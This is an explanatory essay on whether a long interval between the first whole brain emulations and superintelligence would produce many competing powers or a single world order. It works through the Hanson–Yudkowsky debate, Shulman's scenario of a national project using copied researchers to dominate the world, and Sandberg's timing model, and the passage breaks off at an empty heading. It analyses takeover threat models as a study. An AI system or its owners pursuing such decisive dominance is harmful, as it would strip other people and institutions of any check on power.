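# Would a long interval between the first brain emulations and a singularity lead to many powers or to one?

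## Emulations, the gap and the singleton: what the question means

A whole brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Older texts call it an upload or a bot. Nobody has built one. If one existed, its owners could copy it like any other program and run it faster than a living brain, and such copies might take over much of the world's work within a few years. Since 2008 a small group of writers has disagreed about what would follow, with some expecting political power to stay spread among many states, firms and groups, and others expecting a single order to end up above all the rest. Much depends on how long emulations would exist before a mind far more capable than any human appeared.

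### What an emulation is

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes scanning the structure of one brain in detail and making a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The report distinguishes this from a simulation, which only has to reproduce a system's outward results. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of detail. In the report's notation, a system has a state x that changes according to its inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A program simulates the system if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the system if its rule of change is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

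Probably no program could meet that standard exactly for a brain, because brains very likely contain chaotic dynamics, and chaotic systems that start in even slightly different states diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise in the brain. An emulation that passed would do something the original might have done, though not exactly what the original would have done.

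Emulating a brain requires three technologies. Scanning must record the position and type of each part of each neuron, including the synapses through which neurons signal one another. Models of brain cells must describe how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Computers must be powerful enough to run all these models at once. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described the likely procedure, in which a brain is frozen, sliced and scanned. Image-processing software then rebuilds a three-dimensional map of the neurons and the strengths of their connections, and a computer runs the map with models of its basic elements. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson expected adequate scans and hardware within a few decades if trends continued, but thought the cell models might take longer.

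In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a recent survey of the field, Schons adds recordings of active living neurons, which researchers need to set the values in the cell models. The closest thing to a human brain model that Schons reports is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, which ran 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 graphics processors for about five minutes of brain time, at 1/120 of natural speed. The team had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show single cells, so the program did not emulate anyone's brain by Sandberg and Bostrom's standard.

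Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that a team could emulate a brain using only a database of low-level facts about it and the local rules by which its states change, without knowing how the parts produce thought. If they are right, a project might have a working human-level mind and little idea how to make a better one, so there could be an interval between the first emulations and anything smarter.

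About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so Hanson argues that emulations could raise the growth rate a great deal by substituting for human workers, while a breakthrough confined to one sector, such as manufacturing, would barely change it. He estimates that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. A firm could train a few emulations intensively and copy only the best. The saved state it copied from (the template) would include the training, so each further worker would need something like a software update instead of a human engineer's long education. Copies also need no childhood, and Bostrom puts the potential doubling time of an upload population at days or less.

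An emulation also thinks faster on more powerful hardware, so an employer with a fixed stock of computers can run many copies at ordinary speed or fewer at high speed. Hanson gives three reasons why emulations would speed up economic growth: people could make workers much faster than they can raise and educate them, the cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and computers would improve faster if they were used more. His forecast assumes only that human ability becomes cheap, so it would hold even if emulations were no more intelligent than people.

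### The debate of 2008

The dispute about power began as an offshoot of a longer one. In late 2008 Hanson, of George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued on their blogs over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself so quickly that a single small project would overtake the rest of the world. They called this "foom". The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and the participants' comments. Both men had argued about the singularity ten years earlier on the Extropians email list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998).

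Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and plans to stay closed until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. His closest historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory first showed the public the computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart understood very early that computers could help people build better computer tools, but his team did not take over any industry.

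On 22 November Hanson wrote about brain emulations, the kind of AI he said he understood best, in a post called "Emulations Go Foom". He pictured dozens of competing projects, secrets that leaked, and a leader unlikely to be much more than a year ahead. Carl Shulman replied in the comments and in a guest post dated the same day. He thought a national project that scanned a few loyal experts could end up controlling the planet. The economist James Miller wrote another guest post and, in the comments, agreed with Shulman about the danger of war. Yudkowsky, whose own concern was AI that programmers design without copying a brain, wrote that Shulman had "said much of what needed saying".

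### Three events with one name

The participants used the word "singularity" in different senses. The oldest idea behind it is the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

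The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge accepted Good's mechanism but defined the singularity by its effect on forecasting. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) describes it as the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Writers often call this the event horizon, since people before it cannot see past it. Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", which is a human-level mind running fast, from strong superhumanity, which is a difference in the quality of the mind. He doubted that speed alone would produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind run fast enough to live a thousand dog years might never reach a human insight. By this distinction, a sped-up emulation is weakly superhuman from its first day but may never become strongly superhuman.

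Hanson uses "singularity" for a jump in the rate of economic growth. His IEEE Spectrum article estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years among farmers, while output in the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Each change of era multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. Another such jump, he writes, would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by his own multipliers gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months. A monthly doubling falls within both ranges, and Hanson grants that the pattern is speculative, more so the further back one looks.

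Yudkowsky had complained about the muddle a year before the debate. In a post on the blog of MIRI (2007), where he worked, he distinguished the intelligence explosion and the event horizon from a third school, which holds that technology accelerates along smooth and predictable curves. He wrote that the moderate versions of these ideas support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts the strong horizon thesis, under which no such prediction is possible. It also contradicts the strong explosion thesis, under which progress would be much faster by then. Hanson fits none of the three schools, because he describes history as steady growth interrupted by rare jumps.

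In his comment on "Emulations Go Foom", Yudkowsky wrote that emulations as Hanson described them were people in silicon instead of carbon. He called their arrival "just more of the same but faster", not Vinge's event horizon or Good's intelligence explosion. But Hanson had assumed that engineers would cut the running cost of emulations by several orders of magnitude, and Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could do so without driving the emulations mad would understand them well enough to upgrade them. So although emulations are not superintelligence, the work of making them cheap might lead there quickly. Hanson answered that his post had assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, and that other scenarios needed posts of their own.

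The gap is the time between the first working human emulation and the arrival of superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. Hanson's assumption left this period open-ended. In a question about a long gap before "the singularity", the word has to mean the arrival of superintelligence. Hanson uses it to mean a jump in growth, which cheap emulations would themselves cause, so on his usage there would be little to ask about. The gap could end through an intelligence explosion or through slow improvement over many years.

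### What counts as a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for the outcome that Shulman feared. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". At a minimum, the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The opposite is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest.

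A democratic world republic is one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton. Its citizens may quarrel, vote governments out and live in different ways, since a singleton "need not be monolithic". The republic qualifies because no province or faction can successfully defy it. If a province could secede and arm itself, the republic would not be a singleton. Even firm control of the whole Earth would not be enough while independent space colonies were within reach.

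Hanson allowed in 2008 that a leading nation might come to dominate the world as much as Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, once did. Such a nation would not be a singleton. Nineteenth-century Britain had the largest navy and an enormous empire, but it could not set taxes in France or forbid Germany to industrialise. Because the definition concerns ability, an empire that could disarm every rival at will would come close to meeting it even if it chose to leave them alone. Shulman had something like this in mind when he called the domination in his own scenario far more extreme than Britain's.

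A treaty body with enforcement powers is harder to classify. Suppose the great powers set up an inspectorate to search laboratories and shut down dangerous projects. If the strongest member can expel the inspectors, the world is still multipolar and the treaty lasts as long as the members want it to. If the inspectorate can overrule even the strongest member, it begins to look like a singleton, though perhaps a very limited one. Bostrom's two powers seem to go beyond arms control, since they include control over taxes and territory. But he also describes a singleton that does little except guarantee security and is almost unnoticed from day to day, and his 2004 essay lists a stable alliance of leading powers among the possible forms. The sensible reading is that the body need not run larger matters such as taxes and territory, but must be able to control them if its position depends on them.

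Emulation could produce a world with no historical parallel, in which nearly everyone alive is a copy of one person. Suppose the copies of one woman have worked for different employers in different countries for years and now disagree about borders, money and religion. If no agency stands above them, their world is multipolar despite their common origin. But Bostrom also counts a population that has converged on fundamentally the same values or goals as an "agency" in a broad sense, even with no government over it. The copies would therefore form a singleton if they continued to agree about fundamentals. Without that agreement or some means of enforcing a decision, common ancestry would not make them one.

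These cases separate three claims that are easily confused. "One group wins" is a claim about shares of wealth or population. Copies of a single talented engineer might come to do most of the world's technical work, for hundreds of firms under dozens of governments, without anyone ruling the world. "One region takes off first" is a claim about timing and place. It was true of Britain, and it could be true of an emulation industry in one country whose firms competed bitterly with each other. A singleton requires control over whatever powers remain, and it could form without any group winning, for instance if roughly equal states agreed to merge. Hanson accepted that emulations would bring much larger inequalities than computers had, and that some teams and perhaps one nation would lead, but he denied that the leader could take over the world. Evidence of an early lead or a lopsided market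 therefore counts against him only if combined with an argument that the leader could turn its advantage into control.

### Three clocks

Whether the interval is long depends on the unit of time. Calendar time is the obvious choice, and it is the right one for processes that depend on biological humans or heavy construction, such as an election, a treaty negotiation or a new chip factory. Hanson expected the first sales of emulations to take months or years, because regulators would have to approve them and customers would have to reorganise around them.

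The gap can also be measured in subjective time, the time a mind lives through. A copy running at a thousand times human speed lives through a thousand years in one calendar year. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine researchers who spend a hundred years studying the relevant work in eight hours, which implies a speed-up of roughly 110,000. A project can run some copies faster than others, so the length of the gap in subjective time depends on how fast the fastest copies run. Subjective time is the relevant measure for research, planning, and changes of loyalty among the copies.

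The last way to measure the gap is in doublings of the economy. This measure suits anything that grows by reinvestment, such as wealth, hardware stocks and the population of emulation copies.

If the gap lasts two calendar years and the fastest emulations run at a thousand times human speed, they will live through 2,000 subjective years, about the time from the Roman Empire to the present. Biological humans will live through only two, hardly enough time to negotiate a serious treaty. If the economy doubles every month, it will double 24 times over the same period and grow nearly 17-million-fold. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson counts nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so those two years would bring almost as much proportional growth as all of human history. Physical limits might well stop the process earlier, as Hanson acknowledges.

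A gap can therefore be short for governments and very long for emulations. In Hanson's pattern, earlier eras each lasted for seven to ten doublings of the economy. If the emulation era did the same and the economy doubled monthly, the era would be over within a year.

The same arithmetic applies to a lead, the calendar time by which the first project is ahead of its nearest rival. If two projects grow along the same curve, doubling every month, and the second is a month behind, it is always half the size of the first. If it is a year behind, the first is 2 to the power of 12, or about 4,000, times as large. In a slow economy, a leader one year ahead has close competitors. Whether they stay close depends on how soon fast growth begins and how much the follower can copy.

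### The argument from a long gap

A hopeful view of the gap comes from Hanson's side of the exchange, although he did not set it out in steps. On this view, if emulations arrive well before superintelligence, many groups will have them by the time anything smarter appears, and no one group will be able to take everything. A longer gap gives followers more time to copy the leader's methods, which supports this view, but it also gives the leader more time to build on its advantage and allows more time for the balance of power to break down.

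The argument has six premises and needs all of them. If any premise is false, a singleton could emerge, but would not necessarily do so.

1. The first project to produce a working emulation is not far ahead of its nearest rival.
2. Its lead does not compound. Emulated researchers improve emulations, but the gains spread to rivals, or run into diminishing returns, before they add up to dominance.
3. Copies of one person do not act as one power. Whoever owns the most popular template does not thereby command a disciplined bloc of millions.
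4. Rivals do not fight to the finish. States and firms that see the stakes still prefer trade, deterrence or agreement to an attempt at outright victory.
5. The balance lasts until the gap ends, on whichever clock governs the forces that might upset it.
6. Superintelligence does not undo the balance when it arrives. Either several powers obtain it at about the same time, or those without it can still hold their own against the one that has it.

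If all six hold, a long gap between the first emulations and the singularity leads to a multipolar outcome.

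## How far ahead the first emulation project would be

The first premise rests on Hanson's estimate, in "Emulations Go Foom", that the leading project would hardly be much more than a year ahead of its nearest rival. He based this estimate on a scenario for the whole race, from the first investors to a transformed economy. Each stage of the scenario depends on an assumption that might be false.

### The race as Hanson imagined it

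An emulation that costs more to run than a human wage, after allowing for its speed, has little commercial value, but exclusive rights to one that costs less would be worth many trillions of dollars. Society might therefore gain from a trillion-dollar attempt with a 1% chance of success. Hanson thought nobody would pay for it, because investors would collect only a small part of the gain and because people who control such sums hear too many clever-sounding crazy schemes. He expected dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance cost less than a billion dollars. He assumes they would all wait for roughly the same price. A government that wanted military power more than profit might start while the price was still too high for everyone else, which would give it a head start that his scenario leaves out.

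Few investors tolerate ten years of losses, so Hanson expected most of the dozens of projects to close within a decade, and the rest to learn from those failures what not to try. They can only learn from failures they can see, as they usually can when a company collapses and its staff look for new jobs. Rivals would learn much less from the failure of a secret military programme.

The estimated one-year lead begins when one project makes an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson thought the lead could be longer if there were many very different methods of emulating a brain, because rivals using other methods would have to retool before they could copy the winner. But he could not imagine that many methods, and he expected even a very expensive success to attract enormous investment to the followers. The estimate therefore depends on the projects using similar methods and on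 more money speeding up the followers' work. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 emulation report, later doubted that more money speeds up AI research much. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), he wrote that ten thousand people working for one year would probably not beat a thousand people working for ten, because some insights and experiments have to wait for earlier ones. Followers do have an easier task than a pioneer, since they know that emulation is possible and may find out how it was done.

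The leader's main task is then to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson expected the first several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily and further savings to be harder, with a few large insights and many small improvements. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could find such savings without understanding the mind being emulated. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably be far more detailed than necessary, so engineers could save a lot by leaving detail out. The important assumption is that many people each find a small part of the savings. If a single idea cut costs a thousandfold, whoever had it could get far ahead of the rest.

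Sales start once an emulation costs much less than the wages of some profession whose members are available to scan. Selling increases the risk of leaks, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible. The first team with a working emulation might not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell might not be the first to reach very low costs, because success would also depend on suppliers, distributors, regulators and thousands of production details. This assumes that the project wants profit and that the state lets it trade. Shulman called the profit motive "a big if", and doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands.

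In the last stage, emulations and their owners dominate the economy. The fastest emulations work on the most valuable problems, such as designing better chips and emulations, and growth settles at a much higher rate. Hanson expects it to settle because researchers will make the easy discoveries first, as people did after farming and industry began. He allows that within a few years the economy might enter an even faster mode of growth or reach the ultimate limits to growth.

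A one-year lead matters much more once the economy doubles every month, and a leader that gained its year in the slow economy might still have it when the fast one begins. In Hanson's scenario, the followers are protected by the months or years of cost-cutting, regulatory approval and reorganisation that pass before a working emulation changes much. Without that period, a one-year lead would be far more serious.

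### Why early leads shrank in the past

Hanson also argued from history. In a June 2008 blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*, he proposed to forecast the next great transition from the statistics of earlier ones and to ignore the details of how it might happen. He counted four earlier transitions: the first animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Early adopters gained an advantage each time, but the advantage seemed to him to get smaller. Humans left the other apes far behind, while the first farmers and the first industrialists had much smaller leads over their neighbours.

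His main explanation is leakage. When two lineages cannot exchange information, one lineage's useful discovery can spread only if its holders multiply and displace the other. No chimpanzee could learn to talk by watching humans, so the benefits of language stayed with humans. But a hunter could learn to plant by watching a farmer, and a manufacturer could buy a steam engine or hire someone who had built one. As people became better at sharing information, the first holders of an insight displaced fewer of the others.

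Interdependence had a similar effect. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but, in Hanson's account, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe because the region's economies were so closely connected. Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders. Hanson inferred that as more of the world becomes interdependent, small groups find it harder to displace large ones.

The remaining explanation is that a leading group has had fewer and fewer generations in which to outbreed the rest. This assumes that a head start always lasts for some fixed fraction of the time in which the economy doubles. With Hanson's doubling times and 25-year generations, a doubling took about 10,000 generations among hunters and 36 among farmers, and takes less than one in an industrial economy. Hanson warned that this explanation depends on the length of a generation, and emulations would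 probably reverse the trend. If the emulation population could double in a day, an economic doubling time of one month would contain about thirty generations, nearly as many as in the farming era.

He thought the other two trends were robust, and concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality. But leakage was uneven in his British example, where inequality was moderate inside the region that shared information and trade, and much greater outside it. If one country or alliance led in emulations, its neighbours and trading partners might do well while everyone else fell far behind.

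Readers of the post also objected that earlier innovations were harder to keep secret. Farmers and factory owners could not easily hide what they were doing, and rivals could take their products apart, but a company that keeps its software on its own servers gives customers nothing to take apart. Know-how has usually spread through people, for example when they change jobs. An emulation project could prevent this in a way no earlier innovator could, because an emulated engineer whose every copy runs on the project's machines cannot leave for a competitor. Shulman pointed out that once such engineers were cheaper than human ones, the project would have less reason to hire outsiders or collaborate with competitors. Less know-how might therefore reach rivals just as the project's lead began to matter.

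Yudkowsky's general objection to Hanson's method applies here too, since he distrusted extending any pattern past a change in its cause. His example was again Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing, which depended on engineers who think at human speed. Hanson himself saw a 25% to 50% chance that his historical series would not continue roughly as before.

### What makes the best project much better than the next

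Six days before his emulation post, Hanson wrote about leads more abstractly in "Friendliness Factors". He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asked what determines how far the best will be from the second best, the average and the worst. He listed fifteen factors, several of which apply directly to emulation.

The first project's lead would depend partly on the number of competitors. As that number grows, the best competitor is further ahead of the average but less far ahead of the second best. With dozens of projects, the leader would therefore tend to have a close rival, even if most of the others were far behind. Greater effort widens the lead, because results vary more when competitors work longer or spend more before anyone measures them. Emulation projects might spend ten years and a fortune before any of them produced an emulation. Leads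 also grow when competitors start with unequal resources, when winning one round helps to win the next, and when a prize costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth.

Other factors on the list narrow the gap between competitors. Shared technical standards help followers understand and use whatever leaks. A firm that buys its parts from others passes some of its gains to its suppliers. Firms that own large stakes in one another care less about which of them wins, so they share more. Several firms can survive if each finds its own niche. For example, one emulation company might have the best lawyers and another the best chip designers. Governments can influence some of these factors with tools such as antitrust law, but they can also make things worse with legal barriers that stop competitors from sharing information and parts.

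Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added several factors. He said that competitors with very different designs will differ more in their results, and that competitors will share information if they have the same values and expect gradual rewards, but not if they think the first to finish gets everything. He also listed binding agreements to share the proceeds of risky ventures. He cared most about adding "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. He thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's laboratory did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea. The clearest case would be emulated researchers who improve emulations, which could make a year's lead grow.

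Much of the disagreement about the length of the lead is about another of the fifteen, which Hanson called lumpy design. Design is lumpy when a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, which produces bigger differences in quality. He argued in 2008 that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He later gave broader evidence in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, saying that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, is not lumpy in any field, and that most innovation consists of little things with an occasional bigger one.

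Technologies usually improve step by step because people design them that way, but emulation may be an exception because a project would be taking a finished design from nature. One participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, made this point by comparing emulation to theft. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked vault, its neighbours could improve their lock-picking tools a little every year and still have none of the nanotechnology until the day they opened the lock, when they would have all of it. Similarly, many small advances in neuroscience could lead to emulation arriving suddenly.

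The analogy is persuasive about the size of the jump but is little help in estimating the length of the lead. If twenty teams are picking similar locks with tools they all read about in the same journals, the second team may open its vault a few weeks after the first. A long lead also requires one team to have something that the others lack and cannot quickly get.

### How long a project could keep its method secret

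Shulman did not think leaks would come fast enough. He wrote that organisations quite commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and mentioned Google and the hedge fund Renaissance. Armed forces have kept many secrets for much longer when the people involved supported the aim. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, he argued, but its counterintelligence against the Nazis was more successful.

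Hanson replied that he had not claimed secrets are never kept, only that human projects leak much more than humans leaked to chimpanzees. This is surely true, but a project could leak far more than humans did to chimpanzees and still hold a lead of a year or two. Even a badly kept secret can preserve a lead for years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project, yet it did not test its own bomb until 1949, four years after the United States.

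Selling the product would not necessarily expose it either. Yudkowsky noted that many information companies keep their source code private and sell a service. Shulman imagined emulations writing music, books and computer games, which an ordinary website would sell to customers who did not know who had made them. The emulations' data would never leave the building. Hanson had treated sales as the point when leaks became likely, which is most plausible if customers want emulations on their own computers.

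Secrecy would also be fragile, though, because a spy who stole the file of an emulated engineer would have the engineer herself, including all her training and her knowledge of how the project works. Stolen plans for a jet engine are less useful, since the thieves still have to find people who can build it. The emulated engineer might refuse to help, but the thieves could run her as soon as they had suitable computers. Leaks from an emulation project might be rarer than leaks from a car company, but any one of them could eliminate the project's entire lead.

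### Which technology comes last

This report has so far treated the first emulation as a single event on a particular date. Its effect on the balance between projects depends on which of the three necessary technologies (scanning, models of brain cells, and computing power) matures last. Hanson made this point in "Total Tech Wars", a week after his emulation post.

Suppose scanning and cell models are ready long before computers are cheap enough. Anyone with enough money can then run an emulation, but at first it costs far more than the person it replaces. As computing gets cheaper, emulations become worth using in the best-paid jobs, then in ordinary ones, and they displace human workers gradually. Everybody can see the price falling, and rivals have years to learn the methods. Keeping its methods secret gives the leader little advantage during this time, because the price of hardware holds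 everyone back.

Now suppose that computers are already cheap and only the cell models are missing. The first group to complete them can immediately run emulations for far less than a human wage, and Hanson accepted that it might gain enormous wealth to use as it liked. Because the first working emulation is already cheap, there is no period of costly emulations in which the followers were supposed to catch up.

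In a later post, *Bad Emulation Advance*, he applied this to the news. IBM had announced the largest brain simulation so far, with a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, more than a cat has, and the US military research agency DARPA was spending at least $40 million on a processor that would imitate a mammal's brain. Hanson considered this bad news because such spending brings forward the technology he would rather see arrive last, and makes it more likely that emulation will be delayed until a burst of insight and then arrive suddenly. This worry is compatible with his doubts about a singleton, since a group can quickly become very rich without being able to overrule everyone else.

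Scanning might also come last. Sandberg expects that the world would then have few scanned brains and many copies of each, so much would depend on whose brains were scanned. Tracing neurons through scanned tissue is still slow. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of brain tissue an hour. At that rate a cubic millimetre would take about 20 months, though many machines could share the work.

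James Miller's guest post, "Billion Dollar Bots", describes the warning a world short of computing power would get. Hardware and software can substitute for each other, he argued, so the first emulation could run on poor software and a vast amount of hardware. Some firm or rich individual would fund it at a loss for the prestige. A group with $300 million would rent idle capacity rather than buy a computer, which could give it roughly $3 billion worth of machines for a thousand hours, not necessarily consecutive. The emulation might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. It would be useless as a worker, but it would prove that emulation was possible, and everyone who knew the trend in computing costs would understand that cheaper emulations were coming.

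Hardware prices give a rough estimate of the delay. If an emulation running at a tenth of human speed needs $3 billion of hardware, one running at full speed needs about $30 billion. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, suggests that emulations begin to compete with human workers at around a million dollars each. The cost would have to fall 30,000-fold, which is about fifteen halvings, or thirty years if computing halves in price every two years. If better software provided a thousandfold saving, at the low end of what Hanson expected, about five halvings would remain, and the delay would be about ten years.

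Ten years gives a rival plenty of time to close a one-year lead, and governments plenty of time to take an interest. Miller expected governments to spend trillions once the outcome was obvious. So a costly first emulation would probably shorten the lead and move it from a company that wants customers to a state that may prefer secrecy.

### Sandberg's estimate of the order

Nobody knows which technology needed for emulation will arrive last, but Sandberg made his guesses explicit in a paper. He assumed that an emulation becomes possible when enough computing power exists, some project can afford it, a scanner can capture a whole human brain in the necessary detail, and neuroscientists can turn the scan into a working model. He drew random values for each of these, computed the date on which the last condition was met, and repeated this 100,000 times.

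The computing requirement depends on how finely the program has to represent the brain. Sandberg centred his guess on detailed electrical models of neurons and allowed for coarser and finer levels. He assumed budgets from a million to a billion dollars. He projected the price of computing by fitting curves to historical data, with the curves eventually flattening because of physical limits. He assumed that serious work on scanning would start within the following 30 years and take about a decade, give or take another decade. He thought neuroscience was the hardest part to estimate, and gave it a much wider spread of 30 years.

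In the model's scenarios where emulation arrives, the median date is 2064. Half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% fall before 2040. In a fifth of all scenarios, emulation never arrives because computing never becomes good enough. Computing is the last technology to be ready in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These shares depend heavily on the curve for computing, as Sandberg's own alternatives show.

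| Computing data and curve | Median arrival, if it happens | Last technology to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Main data set, curve that flattens | 2064 | Computing 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Older data set, curve that flattens | 2059 | Neuroscience 51%, computing 32%, scanning 17% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | Computing in most cases |

The median moves by only five years between the first two rows, but the most likely bottleneck changes from computing to neuroscience. That change hardly matters for a forecast of dates, but it matters a great deal for the length and value of a lead, because the transition would be gradual if computing were the bottleneck and sudden if neuroscience were.

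Sandberg also calculated how many emulations a million dollars would buy on the day the first became possible, which he called the overshoot. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the number is between one and one thousandth, and a single emulation at the low end costs the entire billion-dollar budget. If another technology comes last, the number can be huge. The most tightly clustered half of his scenarios stayed below a thousand emulations per million dollars, but a quarter exceeded several billion and a tenth exceeded 10 to the power of 16. Sandberg did not know how seriously to take the most extreme numbers, which occur when the brain proves unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after decades of progress in hardware.

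He described the two kinds of arrival much as Hanson and Miller did. If computing is the last requirement to be met, researchers emulate small animals first and there is plenty of warning. If neuroscience is last, the breakthrough may come after the public has given up on the field. Most of his emulations used more power than a living brain, and some used more than the world's electricity supply, so early emulations on scarce hardware might spread even more slowly than their purchase price suggests. Late ones would be cheap to run as well as to buy.

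Sandberg says that the results should be taken "with a great deal of salt", since they largely combine his own guesses. He left out the help that good scans would give to neuroscience, and that help might make neuroscience less likely to come last. The dates matter less here than the order, and in any case *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a recent memo, finds it unlikely that emulation will mature before superintelligent AI. The model also contains no competing projects, so it can show that a jump would be large but not that one group would make it alone.

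### Surplus hardware

The general argument behind the overshoot is older than the model. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a popular forecast of human-level AI before 2060, in which computers soon match the brain's processing power at a low price and the right software follows within two decades. In his blog summary of their talk, Sandberg explained why the speed of progress after that depends on whether the software is easy to develop.

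If software is easy, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as anyone can afford the hardware. It will fill the largest computer available, so its owners will have to wait for more hardware before they can run many more copies. If software is hard, hardware will improve for years past the level of the brain before researchers succeed, and they will then be able to run a great many copies, or very fast ones, at once. This surplus is often called a hardware overhang. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and gradual singularity, and pessimists a late and sharp one. He thought a late but smooth singularity was hard to defend. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the same reasoning to argue that soon after AI systems automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more of them than there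 are leading human researchers.

Sandberg noted that the overhang also applies to emulations if neuroscience delays them long enough. But the 2010 argument about AI assumes that hardware will pass the brain's requirements fairly soon and treats only the difficulty of the software as uncertain, whereas nobody knows how much computing an emulation needs. If the program must follow individual molecules, computing could remain the bottleneck into the next century, and emulation would then arrive both late and gradually. The run with steady exponential growth in Sandberg's later model has this result, with a median date of 2115 and little surplus. A late date is therefore a bad sign for the balance of power only if neuroscience causes the delay.

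Sandberg concluded that work on scanning and emulation-related neuroscience now would make it more likely that computing is the last of the required technologies to be ready, and so that the transition is gradual. This fits Hanson's complaint about IBM. Work on faster chips makes a gradual transition less likely, though Sandberg did not expect anyone to want to slow that work down.

Surplus hardware lets the leading project do more during its lead, but it does not lengthen the lead, because followers can use the hardware too. Once they discover or steal the missing cell model, they can fill their own data centres with emulations. With a billion dollars for computers and a one-year lead, a project could run one emulation for that year at the bottom of Sandberg's range for scarce hardware, or a million if there were enough surplus to run a thousand emulations per million dollars.

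## Whether emulated researchers would turn a small lead into dominance

A project with a year's lead and enough computing power to run many emulations could spend that year reducing the computing power each emulation needs. Each reduction would let it run more emulated researchers, who could look for further reductions. The second premise of the argument from a long gap is that this loop would not put the leader too far ahead for its rivals to catch up. Shulman thought it would, and he wrote the loop as an equation in his guest post of 22 November 2008, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff".

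### When an emulated engineer costs less than a human one

Shulman starts from the point when the project can run a copy of one of its own engineers for less than the copy could earn. Before then, he imagines a billion-dollar effort that needs thousands of scientists and engineers, of widely varying quality, who learn as they go. Afterwards the project has little reason to recruit, because it can train a copy in an unfamiliar field at high speed and then duplicate her as often as it likes. The pace of research is then limited by the supply of computers rather than the supply of experts.

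If a few thousand people of mixed ability were still making good progress, he argues, millions of copies of the best of them should make far more, even with diminishing returns. A government could give the project a large share of the country's server farms. A private project might secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled such machines, and prove its success by producing a complex original text the moment they asked for one. (That proof would no longer work, since ordinary language models can do the same.)

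Shulman's "millions" of copies depend on how much hardware exists. At the break-even point, a copy costs about as much to run as an engineer earns. If that is $100,000 a year, a million copies need $100 billion worth of computing a year. The project can have this workforce at once only if hardware is already plentiful when emulation arrives. Otherwise it must first find large savings with a much smaller staff.

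The equation has three quantities:

- s is the stock of knowledge, measured as the number of standard researcher-years spent so far on improving the design.
- h is the amount of hardware the project has, in generic units.
- e is efficiency, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

A project with h units of hardware, each running e emulated researchers, has h·e researchers, and its stock of knowledge s grows at the rate ds/dt = h·e(s). Efficiency e depends on s because research reduces the hardware each emulation needs. Shulman holds h fixed in the short run and concludes that steady doubling would be a coincidence, because it would require "a very specific function" e(s), and a different one for each value of h. Self-improvement would become very slow if the returns were much lower, while ten times the hardware would produce an immediate explosion.

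### Three shapes of growth

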